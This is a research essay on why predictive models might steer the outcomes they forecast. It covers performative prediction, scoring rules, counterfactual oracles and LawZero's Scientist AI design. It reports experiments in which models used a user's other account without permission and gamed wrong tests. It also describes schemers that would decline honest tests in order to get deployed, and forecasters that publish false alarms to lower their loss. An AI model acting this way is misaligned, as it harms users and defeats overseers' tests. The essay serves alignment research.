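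Another pair of experiments tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 144 simulated tasks with software tools, some of which were made to return errors. In one run, the model had to pay a bill but found too little money in the account. It tried to add funds, failed, looked up the user's other accounts and paid from one of them without permission. Violations became more severe on average as errors accumulated. The evidence that the models also got better at the tasks is weaker, because Pan plots helpfulness as a running total over tasks with up to a given number of errors. The scores are never negative, so the total can't fall, whether or not the models improve.

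These loops optimise, but it is less clear how much of the optimisation comes from the network. Suppose the bank's publisher wants more readers, and alarming bulletins attract them. After a good rumour, the publisher asks the frozen predictor for 11 drafts and prints "fail" if any draft contains it. Each draft has a 20% chance of being "fail", so the printed word is "fail" 91% of the time, which raises the bank's chance of failing from 40% to 76%. The network's probabilities never change, and a coin weighted to give "fail" 20% of the time would produce the same result. A utility node for readership belongs in a diagram of the publisher and the predictor together, and we can't infer from it whether the predictor alone prefers anything.

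Pan's models contributed more than random variation. GPT-4's prompt included its previous tweet and instructions to improve on it. In the tool tasks, no outside step selected the best output, so the new plan after each error came from the model. The experiments show that optimisation can occur during use without a training signal. But developers had already fine-tuned these commercial models to follow instructions, so the experiments don't establish that a network trained only to predict text would behave this way.

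Later work has taken up the idea. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, treats reward hacking during use as a category alongside reward hacking in training. Chen and colleagues tested a narrower form of reward hacking during use on 184 programming tasks. They swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each task, so that a correct program would fail both. After each attempt, they showed the model one failed test. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, got worse over the attempts, often by giving up a correct program to satisfy a wrong test.

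| Model | Hacking errors before the added training | After it | After it, with wrong tests in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 61 | 196 | 119 |
| Qwen3 8B | 229 | 855 | 85 |

The added training rewarded one program at a time, so it gave the models no incentive to influence later contexts. The errors still rose once the models worked in a loop. A training diagram that shows no such incentive therefore does not guarantee good behaviour in use, where the model's outputs can affect later contexts. But these errors are poor evidence of a world-directed preference, because the models could not alter the tests and mostly relied on feedback that happened to be wrong.

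### Selecting which model to release

Developers often test several versions of a model and release the one they like best. This adds a path that the training loss does not show:

Trial bulletins → Trial banks → Developers' judgement → Release

Suppose a developer is choosing between the faithful copier and the network that switches to "hold" for real depositors, which have the same training loss. The developer tries each on one bank, releases the network whose bank survives, and tosses a coin if both survive or both fail. The network that writes "hold" is released with probability 0.625. If we mark Release as the utility node, the diagram admits a control incentive on the bank, although the pretraining diagram did not.

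Krueger and colleagues showed the effect of an outer selection step in a small prediction task. The best guess for each of two numbers is zero, but a guess above 0.5 for one makes the other easier to predict at the next step. Ordinary gradient descent learned the intended guesses. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners now often guessed above 0.5, even though the loss function was the same. Choosing among a handful of finished models is a much weaker form of selection, because it can only favour a trait that one of them already has.

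*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies this reasoning to cognitive patterns, which it defines as computations within an AI that influence the AI's actions. In its basic causal graph, a pattern's actions lead to reward, and reward leads to influence in deployment, because reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns behind rewarded actions. We judge how strongly training selects for a pattern by asking how much the pattern's actions contribute to its later influence.

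Three kinds of motivation do equally well in this graph. "Fitness-seekers" aim at reward, at influence in deployment, or at something close to these. "Schemers" want something that deployment would help them achieve, and seek influence for that reason. "Kludges" are bundles of narrower drives that together earn full reward. In the bank example, all three have the same training loss. A fitness-seeker would aim for low loss, a schemer would predict the archive accurately so that it would be released and could save banks later, and a kludge would consist of habits such as giving "fail" a probability of 0.8 after bad rumours.

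The schemer exposes a limit of the control-incentive criterion, which picks out variables that lie between a decision and a utility. Here the bank lies beyond both the loss and the release:

Prediction → Loss → Release → Later bulletins → Bank

With either Loss or Release as the utility node, there is no control incentive on this later bank, but training does not penalise a pattern that aims to save it. The post makes a similar point about process-based supervision, which rewards a system for how it works rather than for its results. Removing the arrow from results to reward weakens selection for motivations that aim at those results, but does not change selection for schemers.

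Testing before release changes the ranking. The post describes "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a high reward for harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker takes the offer and reveals itself, so the developers can retrain or reject it. A schemer has reason to decline, because it wants to be deployed. The extra arrow lowers the ranking of reward-seekers, but may raise that of schemers the developers fail to recognise.

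One reader asked whether the graph's arrow from reward to influence holds only for the few models that developers release, and felt that it assumed a drive for power. The reply was that "influence" means only a pattern's effect on behaviour in deployment. Another reader asked what happens if a model keeps learning after release. The suggested answer was that the graph should then refer to influence at a particular time. The post accepts that the graph would be of little help if motivations depend heavily on the order in which training shaped them, since one graph of a typical episode could not represent that history.

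The most serious omission is reflection, a system's reasoning about its own aims. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, concedes that reflection might be the dominant cause of AI motivations, and adds that motivations may also change through communication and memory during deployment.

For a plain text predictor, the objection about priors matters most. Selection on training loss cannot separate the three kinds of motivation, so the outcome depends on which of them gradient descent tends to produce. The post notes that there are many more possible schemers than fitness-seekers, because almost any long-term goal could lead to scheming. A commenter replied that this count proves nothing without an account of which computations neural networks readily learn. Porby's argument for the opposite conclusion, that gradient descent would rarely arrive at a hidden goal,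 also lacks such an account.

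## Scoring forecasts that affect their own outcome

The bank predictor has so far copied words from an archive of human bulletins. Developers could instead ask a model to forecast events directly and score it on what happens. Some researchers have proposed oracles, AIs that only answer questions, as a safer alternative to agents. But people act on forecasts, so an oracle's forecast can change the outcome it is scored on.

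### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives a forecast p a score S(p, y) when the outcome is y. Let S(p, q) be the average score when outcomes follow the probabilities q. The rule is proper if

S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q,

so that no forecast scores better than the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if every other forecast scores worse. Log loss with its sign reversed is a strictly proper score. So is the negative of the quadratic loss, (y − p)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

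These definitions hold q fixed while the forecaster chooses p. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions performative when they break this assumption by changing the probability of what they predict. In their example, a lender judges an applicant to be risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast that nobody acts on does not change the outcome, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this field, is too broad in holding that performative predictions occur whenever a model makes predictions about people.

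### A published probability of failure

Suppose the predictor now publishes a probability p that the bank will fail, and depositors react to the number. The true probability of failure is then

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

It runs from 0.3 after a forecast of 0 to 0.8 after a forecast of 1, the same rates that followed "hold" and "fail". A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, which means it is still correct after people have read it. The only fixed point here is p = 0.6. The expected quadratic loss is

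f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = f(p) − 2p f(p) + p² = 0.3 − 0.1p.

The honest forecast of 0.6 has a loss of 0.24. The loss is lowest at p = 1, where it is 0.2 and the bank fails with probability 0.8. A forecaster that minimises this loss therefore overstates the risk of failure by 20 percentage points, and its forecast raises that risk from 60% to 80%.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) splits the expected loss into (p − f)² for the forecast's error and f(1 − f) for the unpredictability of the outcome. These terms are 0 and 0.24 at p = 0.6, and 0.04 and 0.16 at p = 1. The false alarm at p = 1 is less accurate but makes the outcome easier to predict, so its expected loss is lower (0.20 rather than 0.24).

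The loss has no term for bank failures themselves. If depositors were calmer and f(p) were 0.2 + 0.5p, the expected loss would be 0.2 + 0.1p. The best forecast would then be 0, which would lower the failure rate to 20% from the 40% that an honest forecast would produce. Minimizing the loss favors whichever outcome the forecast can make more certain, which may be the bank's failure or its survival depending on how depositors respond.

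Log loss has the same problem, but in a milder form because it penalises confident mistakes without limit. With the original depositors, log loss is lowest at a forecast of about 0.82, where the true probability is about 0.71.

### How far the best forecast is from an honest one

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the bank is a typical case. For any strictly proper rule and any fixed point other than complete certainty, they construct a world in which that point is the only fixed point and another forecast scores better. They also prove that if f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, with probability 1 no forecast short of certainty is both honest and optimal.

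This happens because a small exaggeration adds very little error, while the gain from a more predictable outcome is proportional to the size of the exaggeration. For example, raising the forecast from 0.6 to 0.62 raises the true probability from 0.6 to 0.61. The error part of the loss rises by only 0.0001, because it is a square, while the unpredictability part falls by 0.0021.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error. For the quadratic loss on a yes-or-no question, the best forecast differs from the true probability by at most the steepest slope of f multiplied by the forecast's distance from one half. For the bank, this limit is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the actual error is 0.2.

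When there are only two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The proof uses rules whose stakes grow exponentially with p. Such a rule, if it kept the bank forecaster within one percentage point of the truth, would penalize a small misreport near two thirds about 4,000 times as heavily as the same misreport near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes this uneven, and they point out that a model trained on one might forecast badly wherever the stakes are low. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can reduce the error below a minimum that grows with the forecaster's influence.

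In simulations, they drew 1,000 random linear functions f over five outcomes and found the best quadratic-score forecast for 948 of them, having stopped the other runs after two minutes. The average straight-line distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, compared with 0.28 for the bank forecaster. Errors tended to be larger when the forecaster had more influence (a correlation of 0.31) and when the fixed point was further from an even spread over the outcomes (0.41). These are toy worlds, so the results provide little evidence about how much influence a real forecaster would have.

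### Learning that treats outcomes as given

So far the forecaster has chosen p with its effect on the bank in view. Now suppose that developers train it on records of past banks, publish its forecast, record how often banks fail, and retrain it on those results. Each retraining sets the forecast to the failure rate of the previous round:

p → 0.3 + 0.5p.

If retraining starts from the archive's failure rate of 0.55, the next forecasts are 0.575, 0.5875, 0.594 and so on, approaching 0.6. If it starts from the loss-minimising forecast of 1, they are 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and so on, also approaching 0.6. Each round halves the distance to this fixed point, so retraining removes the false alarm, even though forecasting 1 had a lower loss than forecasting 0.6.

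The same contrast appears in gradient descent. If the calculation holds the failure rate fixed at its current value, the slope of the quadratic loss is 2(p − f(p)) = p − 0.6, which is zero at the honest forecast, p = 0.6. If the failure rate varies with the forecast, the slope is −0.1 everywhere, so training pushes p up to 1. Whether the forecaster steers the bank therefore depends on whether the optimisation includes the forecast's effect on depositors, which the loss function alone doesn't determine.

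Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it minimises the loss on the data that its own deployment produces, with those data held fixed. They call it performatively optimal if no other model, once deployed, would have a lower loss. The stable forecast for the bank is 0.6 and the optimal one is 1. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) treat the gap between stable and optimal models as a shortcoming of retraining and develop algorithms that directly minimise the loss after deployment. For the bank, a successful algorithm of this kind would publish the false alarm, a forecast of 1.

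Oesterheld and colleagues compare several learning procedures in these terms. Applied to the bank with quadratic loss, their analysis gives the following results.

| Procedure | Does it count the forecast's effect on the outcome? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on each round's results | No | 0.6 |
| Gradient descent on observed outcomes | No | 0.6 |
| No-regret learning, with outcomes taken as given | No | 0.6 |
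| Prediction market with many small traders | Barely | Close to 0.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with the score as reward | Yes | 1 |
| Trying random forecasts and keeping the best scorer | Yes | 1 |
| Selecting learning algorithms by their total score | Yes | Towards 1 |

Regret is how much higher the best alternative forecasts would have scored. If we hold outcomes fixed, average regret goes to zero exactly when the average forecasting error does. If we instead score the alternatives on the outcomes they would have caused, only the false alarm has no regret. In a market, traders with a smaller share of the capital have less incentive to misreport, so a few large traders could still distort the price.

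Settling at a fixed point isn't guaranteed. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data do not change too much when the model changes, and that it can fail to converge if any of these conditions does not hold. If depositors did the opposite of what the forecast suggested, so that f(p) = 1 − p, forecasts starting at 0.2 would alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. If f has jumps, there may be no fixed point. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a pandemic forecast that triggers social distancing whenever it predicts many cases and so always proves wrong.

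There can also be several fixed points. In Oesterheld and colleagues' own bank-run example, f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), and forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-fulfilling. A learner that starts just below 0.6 ends at 0.1, and one that starts just above it ends at 0.9. The quadratic loss is the same at both endpoints, 0.09, so it doesn't favor either one. The starting point determines whether the bank probably survives or probably fails, without any preference on the forecaster's part.

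### Scoring only the error

Boeken and colleagues propose removing the unpredictability part from the score. What remains for the bank is (p − f(p))² = (0.5p − 0.3)², which is lowest at the honest forecast. Nobody knows f(p) directly, so the scorer has to estimate it from n outcomes that follow the same forecast. If a share r of those banks fail, the quantity

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

is correct on average for any n of at least 2. The cost is that the scorer needs repeated outcomes. A forecast about one particular bank on one particular day has only one.

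### Competing forecasters

A regulator could ask what will happen to the bank under each of the regulator's options, instead of asking only whether the bank will fail. If the forecast affects the bank only through the regulator's choice, the true answer for each option does not depend on the forecast. A correct set of answers then always exists, but a single forecaster may still get a better score by lying.

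Suppose a bank survives with probability 0.5 if the regulator guarantees deposits and 0.25 if it does not (the numbers come from a 2010 example by Othman and Sandholm). The regulator picks the option with the higher forecast of survival. If the forecaster is honest, the regulator guarantees deposits and the forecaster's expected quadratic loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead puts survival under the guarantee at 0.2, the regulator offers no guarantee, so the false forecast is never tested and the expected loss falls to 0.19.

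*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) has two or more forecasters compete. Each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores add up to zero. For each option, the regulator believes the most favourable forecast. If two forecasters both tell the lie about the guarantee, each scores zero. If one of them switches to the truth, the regulator offers the guarantee. The honest forecaster's penalty for inaccuracy is then 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the honest one scores 0.09. A forecaster gains nothing by steering the regulator towards a more predictable option, because that makes the competitor's forecast easier too.

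In an equilibrium, no forecaster can gain by being the only one to change its answers. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the regulator takes its best option and has a true forecast for it, though forecasts for the rejected options may be false. Among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules guarantee the best choice and a true forecast for it, so Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

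The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. The options must also be specific. In Hudson's example, a professor who asks only which restaurant to choose leaves the forecaster free to influence the choice of dish.

Hudson tested the method in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes, training networks with a gradient that ran through the decision-maker's choice. Without competition, the networks became more accurate about whichever action was chosen, but their accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

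### Counterfactual oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, remove the incentive by rewarding the oracle only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic scorer rewards the oracle for accuracy once the outcome is known. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before people see the answer. Its best answer is therefore the expected outcome given that nobody reads it.

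Suppose the bank fails with probability 0.3 when depositors see no forecast. The oracle does best by answering 0.3. A false alarm of 1 would raise its expected loss in the hidden cases from 0.21 to 0.7, and it could not influence depositors in those cases because they would not see it. But once depositors read "0.3", the true probability of failure rises to 0.45.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrate this drawback with a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company earns 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were hidden, but not when they were public. For example, if a company would otherwise have earned 6 and the network predicted 6, publishing the prediction raised the profit to 7.8. This mismatch can be useful for warnings, since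 *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that a forecast of risks should ideally prevent what it predicts. The paper proposes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning.

Commenters in the forum discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* also object that the automatic scorer must itself resist manipulation, that learning is slow if hidden cases are rare, and that the oracle's objective must cover only its current question. An oracle whose objective included later copies of itself might still use a public answer to help them.

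Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of safe answers and scores it on what happens after people read its answer. This would not protect the bank. If a correct answer earns one point and nobody reads it, "hold" scores 0.7 on average and "fail" scores 0.3. When depositors do read the answer, "fail" is right 80% of the time and "hold" only 70%, so the oracle answers "fail". Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same when people hear it.

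### A model trained only on past data

Training loss cannot distinguish the faithful copier from the network that writes "hold" for real depositors, and the same problem arises for forecasters. Suppose three networks all forecast 0.55 on the archive. When depositors start to read the forecasts, the first network still forecasts 0.55. The second computes a forecast that will remain accurate after readers react to it, and arrives at 0.6. The third compares the expected losses of different forecasts and publishes 1.

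Oesterheld and colleagues describe how the second network could arise. Supervised training on historical data may produce a system that matches its forecast to its model of the world without considering the forecast's effects. If that world model correctly predicts how people will react, the forecast and the world model adjust to each other and can agree only at a fixed point. The researchers present this as a possibility and warn that a trained model may pursue a different objective in new situations.

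Hudson lists the third network's behaviour as a possible failure of generalisation, in which a model trained on historical data is then used in a setting where it has information that it can influence the outcome. The other routes Hudson lists are an internal search that picks forecasts by expected score, selection pressures such as economic competition, and training methods that do not use gradients. Hudson's experiments don't test the historical-data route, because the gradient through the decision-maker's choice rewarded influence from the start.

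*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a test in which experimenters tell a model that they will try to do whatever it says, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They check whether the model leans towards simple experiments, and repeat the question after telling it that they will ignore the answer. In the bank example, an accurate forecaster should also change its answer between the two conditions, from 0.3 when nobody reads the forecast to 0.6 when depositors do, so a change alone would not show steering. A forecast well above 0.6 would be a sign of steering if the model could predict the depositors' reaction correctly.

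## Training that ignores the consequences of outputs

A forecaster trained only on past data can fit that data perfectly and still start publishing false alarms once people read its forecasts. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, is designing a system meant to make this very unlikely. The system's central component, the Scientist AI Predictor, is a neural network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. The safety case by Bengio and colleagues relies on rewritten training data, a particular training target, and consequence invariance, which means that training updates do not depend on the real-world effects of the model's outputs.

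### Agency and implicit agency

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats agency as a matter of degree with three components. Affordances are the actions available to a system, intelligence is its ability to acquire and use knowledge, and goal-directedness is its capacity to prefer some outcomes in its environment and favour behaviour that leads to them. A goal-directed system favours one outcome over another even when all else is equal. Training a classifier with log loss does not create such a preference, but doubling the weight on one class does.

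By this standard, a language model trained to match a body of human text is not goal-directed relative to that text. It can still reproduce a slant the writers had without adding its own.

Bengio and colleagues define implicit agency as goal-directed behaviour that the designers did not specify and that may not show in the system's stated outputs. They trace it to imitation of human writers and to training that rewards outputs for their effects, such as a rater's approval. A network could also acquire a goal by accident, without any training signal favouring it.

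### Separating "someone wrote X" from "X is true"

Epistemic contextualization rewrites the training text so that every record is true. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements become factual observations. Almost everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a particular source wrote or said something at a particular time. For example, "the Earth is flat" becomes "this website claimed in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which can be true even though the claim itself is false.

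The Predictor also assigns probabilities to latent variables, which here are factual statements whose truth nobody has observed. A component called the Explainer proposes latent statements that might explain a record. When a record contains a claim X, the Explainer's proposals must include "X is true", so the Predictor must learn to assign a probability to X itself.

In the bank example, this separates two probabilities that are mixed together in the archive. After a bad rumour, a human writer writes "fail" with probability 0.8, and the bank fails with probability 0.70, averaged over both possible bulletins. An ordinary text predictor gives only the first number. If the writers always chose "hold" to calm depositors, a text predictor would do the same. The Predictor would instead give a probability of 1 that writers choose "hold" and 0.3 that the bank fails.

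However, Bengio and colleagues point out that one can still recover ordinary next-token probabilities from the Predictor by asking how likely a text is to continue with a given token. Software that sampled from those answers would turn the Predictor back into a text predictor, with the slant of the text it imitates. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore suggest letting public users ask only factual questions, and none about what an agent would do.

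The rewriting also relies on factual statements keeping their meaning in fields such as psychology and politics, where the data consist almost entirely of claims. In an interview recorded in April 2026, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the verified facts mainly teach the network the factual form, which it must then apply to other subjects. The argument for expecting this transfer is that one fact, such as a bank's insolvency, can explain many separate remarks about it. If the transfer failed, "the bank will fail" might come to mean "a well-informed person would say that the bank will fail". The problem of getting a model to report what it believes instead of what a person would say is called eliciting latent knowledge, and Bengio and colleagues claim only a partial solution.

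### The Bayesian posterior as the training target

The training target starts from a prior, P₀, which gives every candidate causal model of the world some probability and favours those with short descriptions. Conditioning the prior on the rewritten dataset D gives the posterior:

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D).

Suppose two causal models fit the bank archive equally well. In the first, depositors react to the bulletin. In the second, they ignore it, and its writers know more about the bank's condition than the rumour reveals. If someone forces the bulletin to be "fail" without knowing the rumour, the bank fails with probability 0.8 in the first model. In the second, forcing the bulletin doesn't affect the bank, so the probability stays at 0.55, the average of 0.70 after a bad rumour and 0.40 after a good one. With equal posterior weight on each model, the probability of failure is 0.675.

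Bengio and colleagues call such an answer honest because the prior and the data determine it, regardless of its effects. It can still be wrong if the data or the prior is poor, or if none of the candidate models is correct.

The training objective J must be zero when the Predictor's answers equal the posterior and positive otherwise. J covers more than log loss on an archive because it includes questions about what will happen after release. A Predictor that gave false reassurance only when real depositors were reading would match the archive but have a positive J. In principle, a hidden change of behaviour after release is therefore an ordinary training error.

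In practice, nobody can compute the posterior exactly, and training uses only a sample of the possible questions. The paper states what the objective and the rewriting must achieve but doesn't give a complete algorithm for either. It relies partly on penalising inconsistencies between the Predictor's answers.

A formal result limits one kind of approximation error, the failure of epistemic caution. For a chosen margin ρ, this occurs when the Predictor's answer is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 but the posterior is more than ρ away from the same extreme. With ρ = 0.1, the Predictor fails in this way if it gives the bank a 96% chance of survival when the posterior is 85%. The result shows that the share of these failures falls to zero as training continues. Every failure of caution involves a sizeable gap between the Predictor's answer and the posterior, and the proof assumes that the share of questions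 with such gaps falls to zero. The result therefore depends almost entirely on that assumption.

### A symmetry test for indifference

The informal rule bans any signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a Predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of releasing its answers. To formalise this, Bengio and colleagues consider every way σ of relabelling possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probability of every event. Applying σ to a Predictor Q means asking it the relabelled questions:

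σQ(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

A Predictor is consequence-invariant if σQ = Q for every such σ. An objective is consequence-invariant if J(σQ) = J(Q). A training process is consequence-invariant if an update from Q to Q′ is exactly as likely as an update from σQ to σQ′.

For example, the depositors have ten equally likely moods, and after "hold" the bank fails in moods 1 to 3. Let σ swap these with moods 8 to 10. An invariant Predictor must give "the bank fails after 'hold'" the same probability as "the mood is 8, 9 or 10", and the correct probability for both is 0.3. A Predictor that answered 0.1 only about the bank, to calm depositors, would fail the test. One that answered 0.1 to both would pass, although both answers would be wrong. The definition detects only errors that treat equally likely outcomes differently.

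The posterior always passes. The dataset belongs to the past, so σD = D, and σ preserves the prior, so

P₀(σy and σx and D) / P₀(σx and D) = P₀(y and x and D) / P₀(x and D).

A random walk shows how the test limits steering. Suppose a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast sets the probability of moving up, between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is self-fulfilling. With a symmetric prior, an invariant Predictor that pushes the number up at position 5 must push it down equally hard at −5. It therefore cannot steer the number to +10 from both sides. It can still steer towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection also depends on whether the Predictor's question language can express the relabelled events, which the paper does not analyse.

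### Permitted and forbidden training signals

| Signal in the bank example | Permitted? |
|---|---|
| Log loss on archived bulletins and bank records | Yes |
| Training on "what would happen if you published 0.9?", with the posterior as target | Yes |
| Reward when the bank survives | No |
| A rater's approval, given before anyone knows the bank's fate | No, because approval is an effect of the answer |
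| Choosing the saved version whose published forecasts were most accurate | No |
| Updating during a run on the results of that run's own published forecasts | No |
| Adding those results to the dataset for a later run | Yes |

The rule forbids more than a control incentive on the bank. It also forbids rewarding the system for changing what a rater believes, which early approval from the rater does even though it creates no control incentive on the bank.

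Retraining on outcomes that published forecasts influenced does not violate the definition if those outcomes enter a later run as ordinary records. The dataset stays fixed during each run, so no update depends on the future effects of the Predictor being trained. If the records include the published forecasts, the next Predictor can learn how the bank's chance of failure depends on the forecast. Software can then search for a forecast that remains correct after publication, which for the bank is 0.6.

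The definition applies to only one run at a time. Over several runs, earlier forecasts shape later data, and when more than one forecast would be self-fulfilling, those earlier forecasts can determine which one the system settles on. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has built the dataset to produce a particular effect. A Predictor that already had a goal could break that assumption for its successors, and the safety theorem does not cover such a sequence of runs.

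Ordinary pretraining on a fixed corpus also satisfies the condition on the objective. Every scored question concerns past text, which σ leaves unchanged, so the loss cannot change either. But pretraining does not separate claims from facts, and its target does not cover questions about release. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* draws the same contrast between a language model, which estimates which words come next, and the Predictor, which estimates whether a statement is true.

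The condition on the training process is harder to satisfy. A network uses the same weights for all its answers, so an update about an archived bank also changes its answers about future banks, and it may change the answers about equally likely futures by different amounts. Bengio and colleagues concede that this condition is difficult to test and may need relaxing. They also leave open exactly how it relates to the informal ban on consequence signals.

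### The guardrail

Ordinary program code, called the scaffold, releases or withholds each answer. It queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm H if the answer goes out, and the probability if it doesn't. It converts both to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if the log-odds with release are higher by at least a threshold α.

Let H be the bank's failure, and suppose its probability is 0.3 when nobody sees a forecast. Publishing the honest forecast of 0.6 raises that probability to 0.6, an increase of about 1.25 in log-odds. A scaffold with α = 1 would withhold this forecast even though it is correct. The Predictor may be indifferent to the bank, but the Predictor and scaffold together favour its survival because the designers wrote that preference into the code.

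### A bound on dangerous Predictors

A Predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit A, compared with releasing nothing. These probabilities come from the posterior, so the theorem measures danger by the best estimate from the data, not by the unknown truth.

To bound the chance of ending up with such a Predictor, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar values of J. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's weights are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. At every step of training,

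probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

The theorem holds because the dangerous share of each band is initially at most R and ends up at most C times its initial value. The share is therefore at most C × R, and averaging over bands gives the same limit. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Formally, the theorem requires only a finite C and a guarantee that training never reaches Predictors that had zero probability at the start. But if C were as large as 1/R, the limit would be 1, which every probability satisfies.

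The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 replies to each user. The theorem does not assume that these errors are independent, but if they were, and each had a probability of 0.01, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument, treating a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with d dimensions, roughly one per question, of which m matter for the harm. If the direction is random, those m dimensions hold an expected m/d of the squared error. Suppose d is 10,000, m is 10, and a Predictor is dangerous only if the share reaches 10%, which is 100 times its expected value. Under the appendix's formula, the probability that a Predictor is dangerous is then at most about 10⁻⁷⁹⁶. The full bound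 adds three terms that can raise this figure: the number of different error patterns that would cause harm, any bias in the starting weights, and any tendency of training to favour those patterns.

These tiny numbers depend on errors being spread over many directions. In a neural network, one internal feature that lowered every estimate of harm could produce thousands of coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the geometric advantage can collapse if harmful errors lie along directions that barely affect the loss. They argue that C should be small because no training signal points towards harm, but in practice neither C nor R can be computed directly.

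One wrong number could bring down a single bank. Predictors that cause this harm need not be rare, so the argument does not rule it out. The argument would apply better to a campaign to bring down many banks over several years.

### What each step needs

| Step | Route to a hidden goal that it should block | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the data | Imitating writers' aims | Correct labels, and factual statements that keep their meaning across subjects |
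| Training towards the posterior | Strategic answers, including a change after release | A workable objective, a neutral prior and neutral data |
| Consequence invariance | Learning to steer from rewards | No consequence signals in updates or in the choice of saved versions |
| Bound on dangerous Predictors | Acquiring a goal by accident | Small C and small R |

The accuracy argument also requires that the data become informative enough to identify the underlying causes and that the causal laws behind past events continue to hold. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to sustain a plan across many answers. Approximation error can come from mislabelled records, the Explainer's limited sample of hypotheses, and the gap between the network's output and the posterior.

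With unlimited computation, the Predictor should approach the posterior. The argument then no longer needs C or R to be small, but it still needs the guardrail to be adequate when the Predictor is honest. Many releases that each look acceptable could together create a large risk. For example, if 100 releases each added 0.05 to the log-odds of a banking crisis, its probability would rise from 1% to 60%.

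### Limits, proposed tests and results so far

The safety case in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, larger agents built on the Predictor, data chosen to manipulate the posterior, hostile queries, or interactions between several Predictors. The guarantee requires training from scratch, so it would not apply to an existing language model fine-tuned in the same way.

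Bengio and colleagues propose testing the rewriting with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about someone's claim, and with checks on translations, paraphrases and contradictions. They would test the bound by searching for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar loss. They would also check whether features visible to the training algorithm, such as gradients, predict which networks are dangerous. Finding many dangerous networks could refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find them would not prove it.

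Bengio described two further experiments to 80,000 Hours. One would train models with fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other would fine-tune an existing model and measure whether deception falls as fine-tuning continues. In early work, most of the open models LawZero tried lost benchmark performance after a little fine-tuning on anything, which Bengio attributes to overfitting on the benchmarks. That loss makes it harder to tell whether the new training reduces a model's abilities.

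None of the papers featured on LawZero's *Research* page in late November 2026 reports results from a trained Predictor. One reports experiments showing that existing language models can detect disturbances to their internal activations. This result is relevant to whether models might recognise training, but it does not test the safety case.

### Criticism and replies

Most published criticism concerns an earlier version of the proposal, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) presented in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The forum post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system cannot infer causes from observation without experiments or causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are available, since causes generally precede effects and humans usually use causal language correctly. The response was that the system would then only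 index what humans already know.

The 2026 design requires causes to come before effects, and Bengio says training can include records of other agents' actions and their results. These would not always be enough to show which explanation is correct. Both explanations of the bank archive respect the order of events, so the Predictor could only give a hedged probability of 0.675 until someone ran an experiment. This limits its knowledge but gives no reason to think it would acquire a goal.

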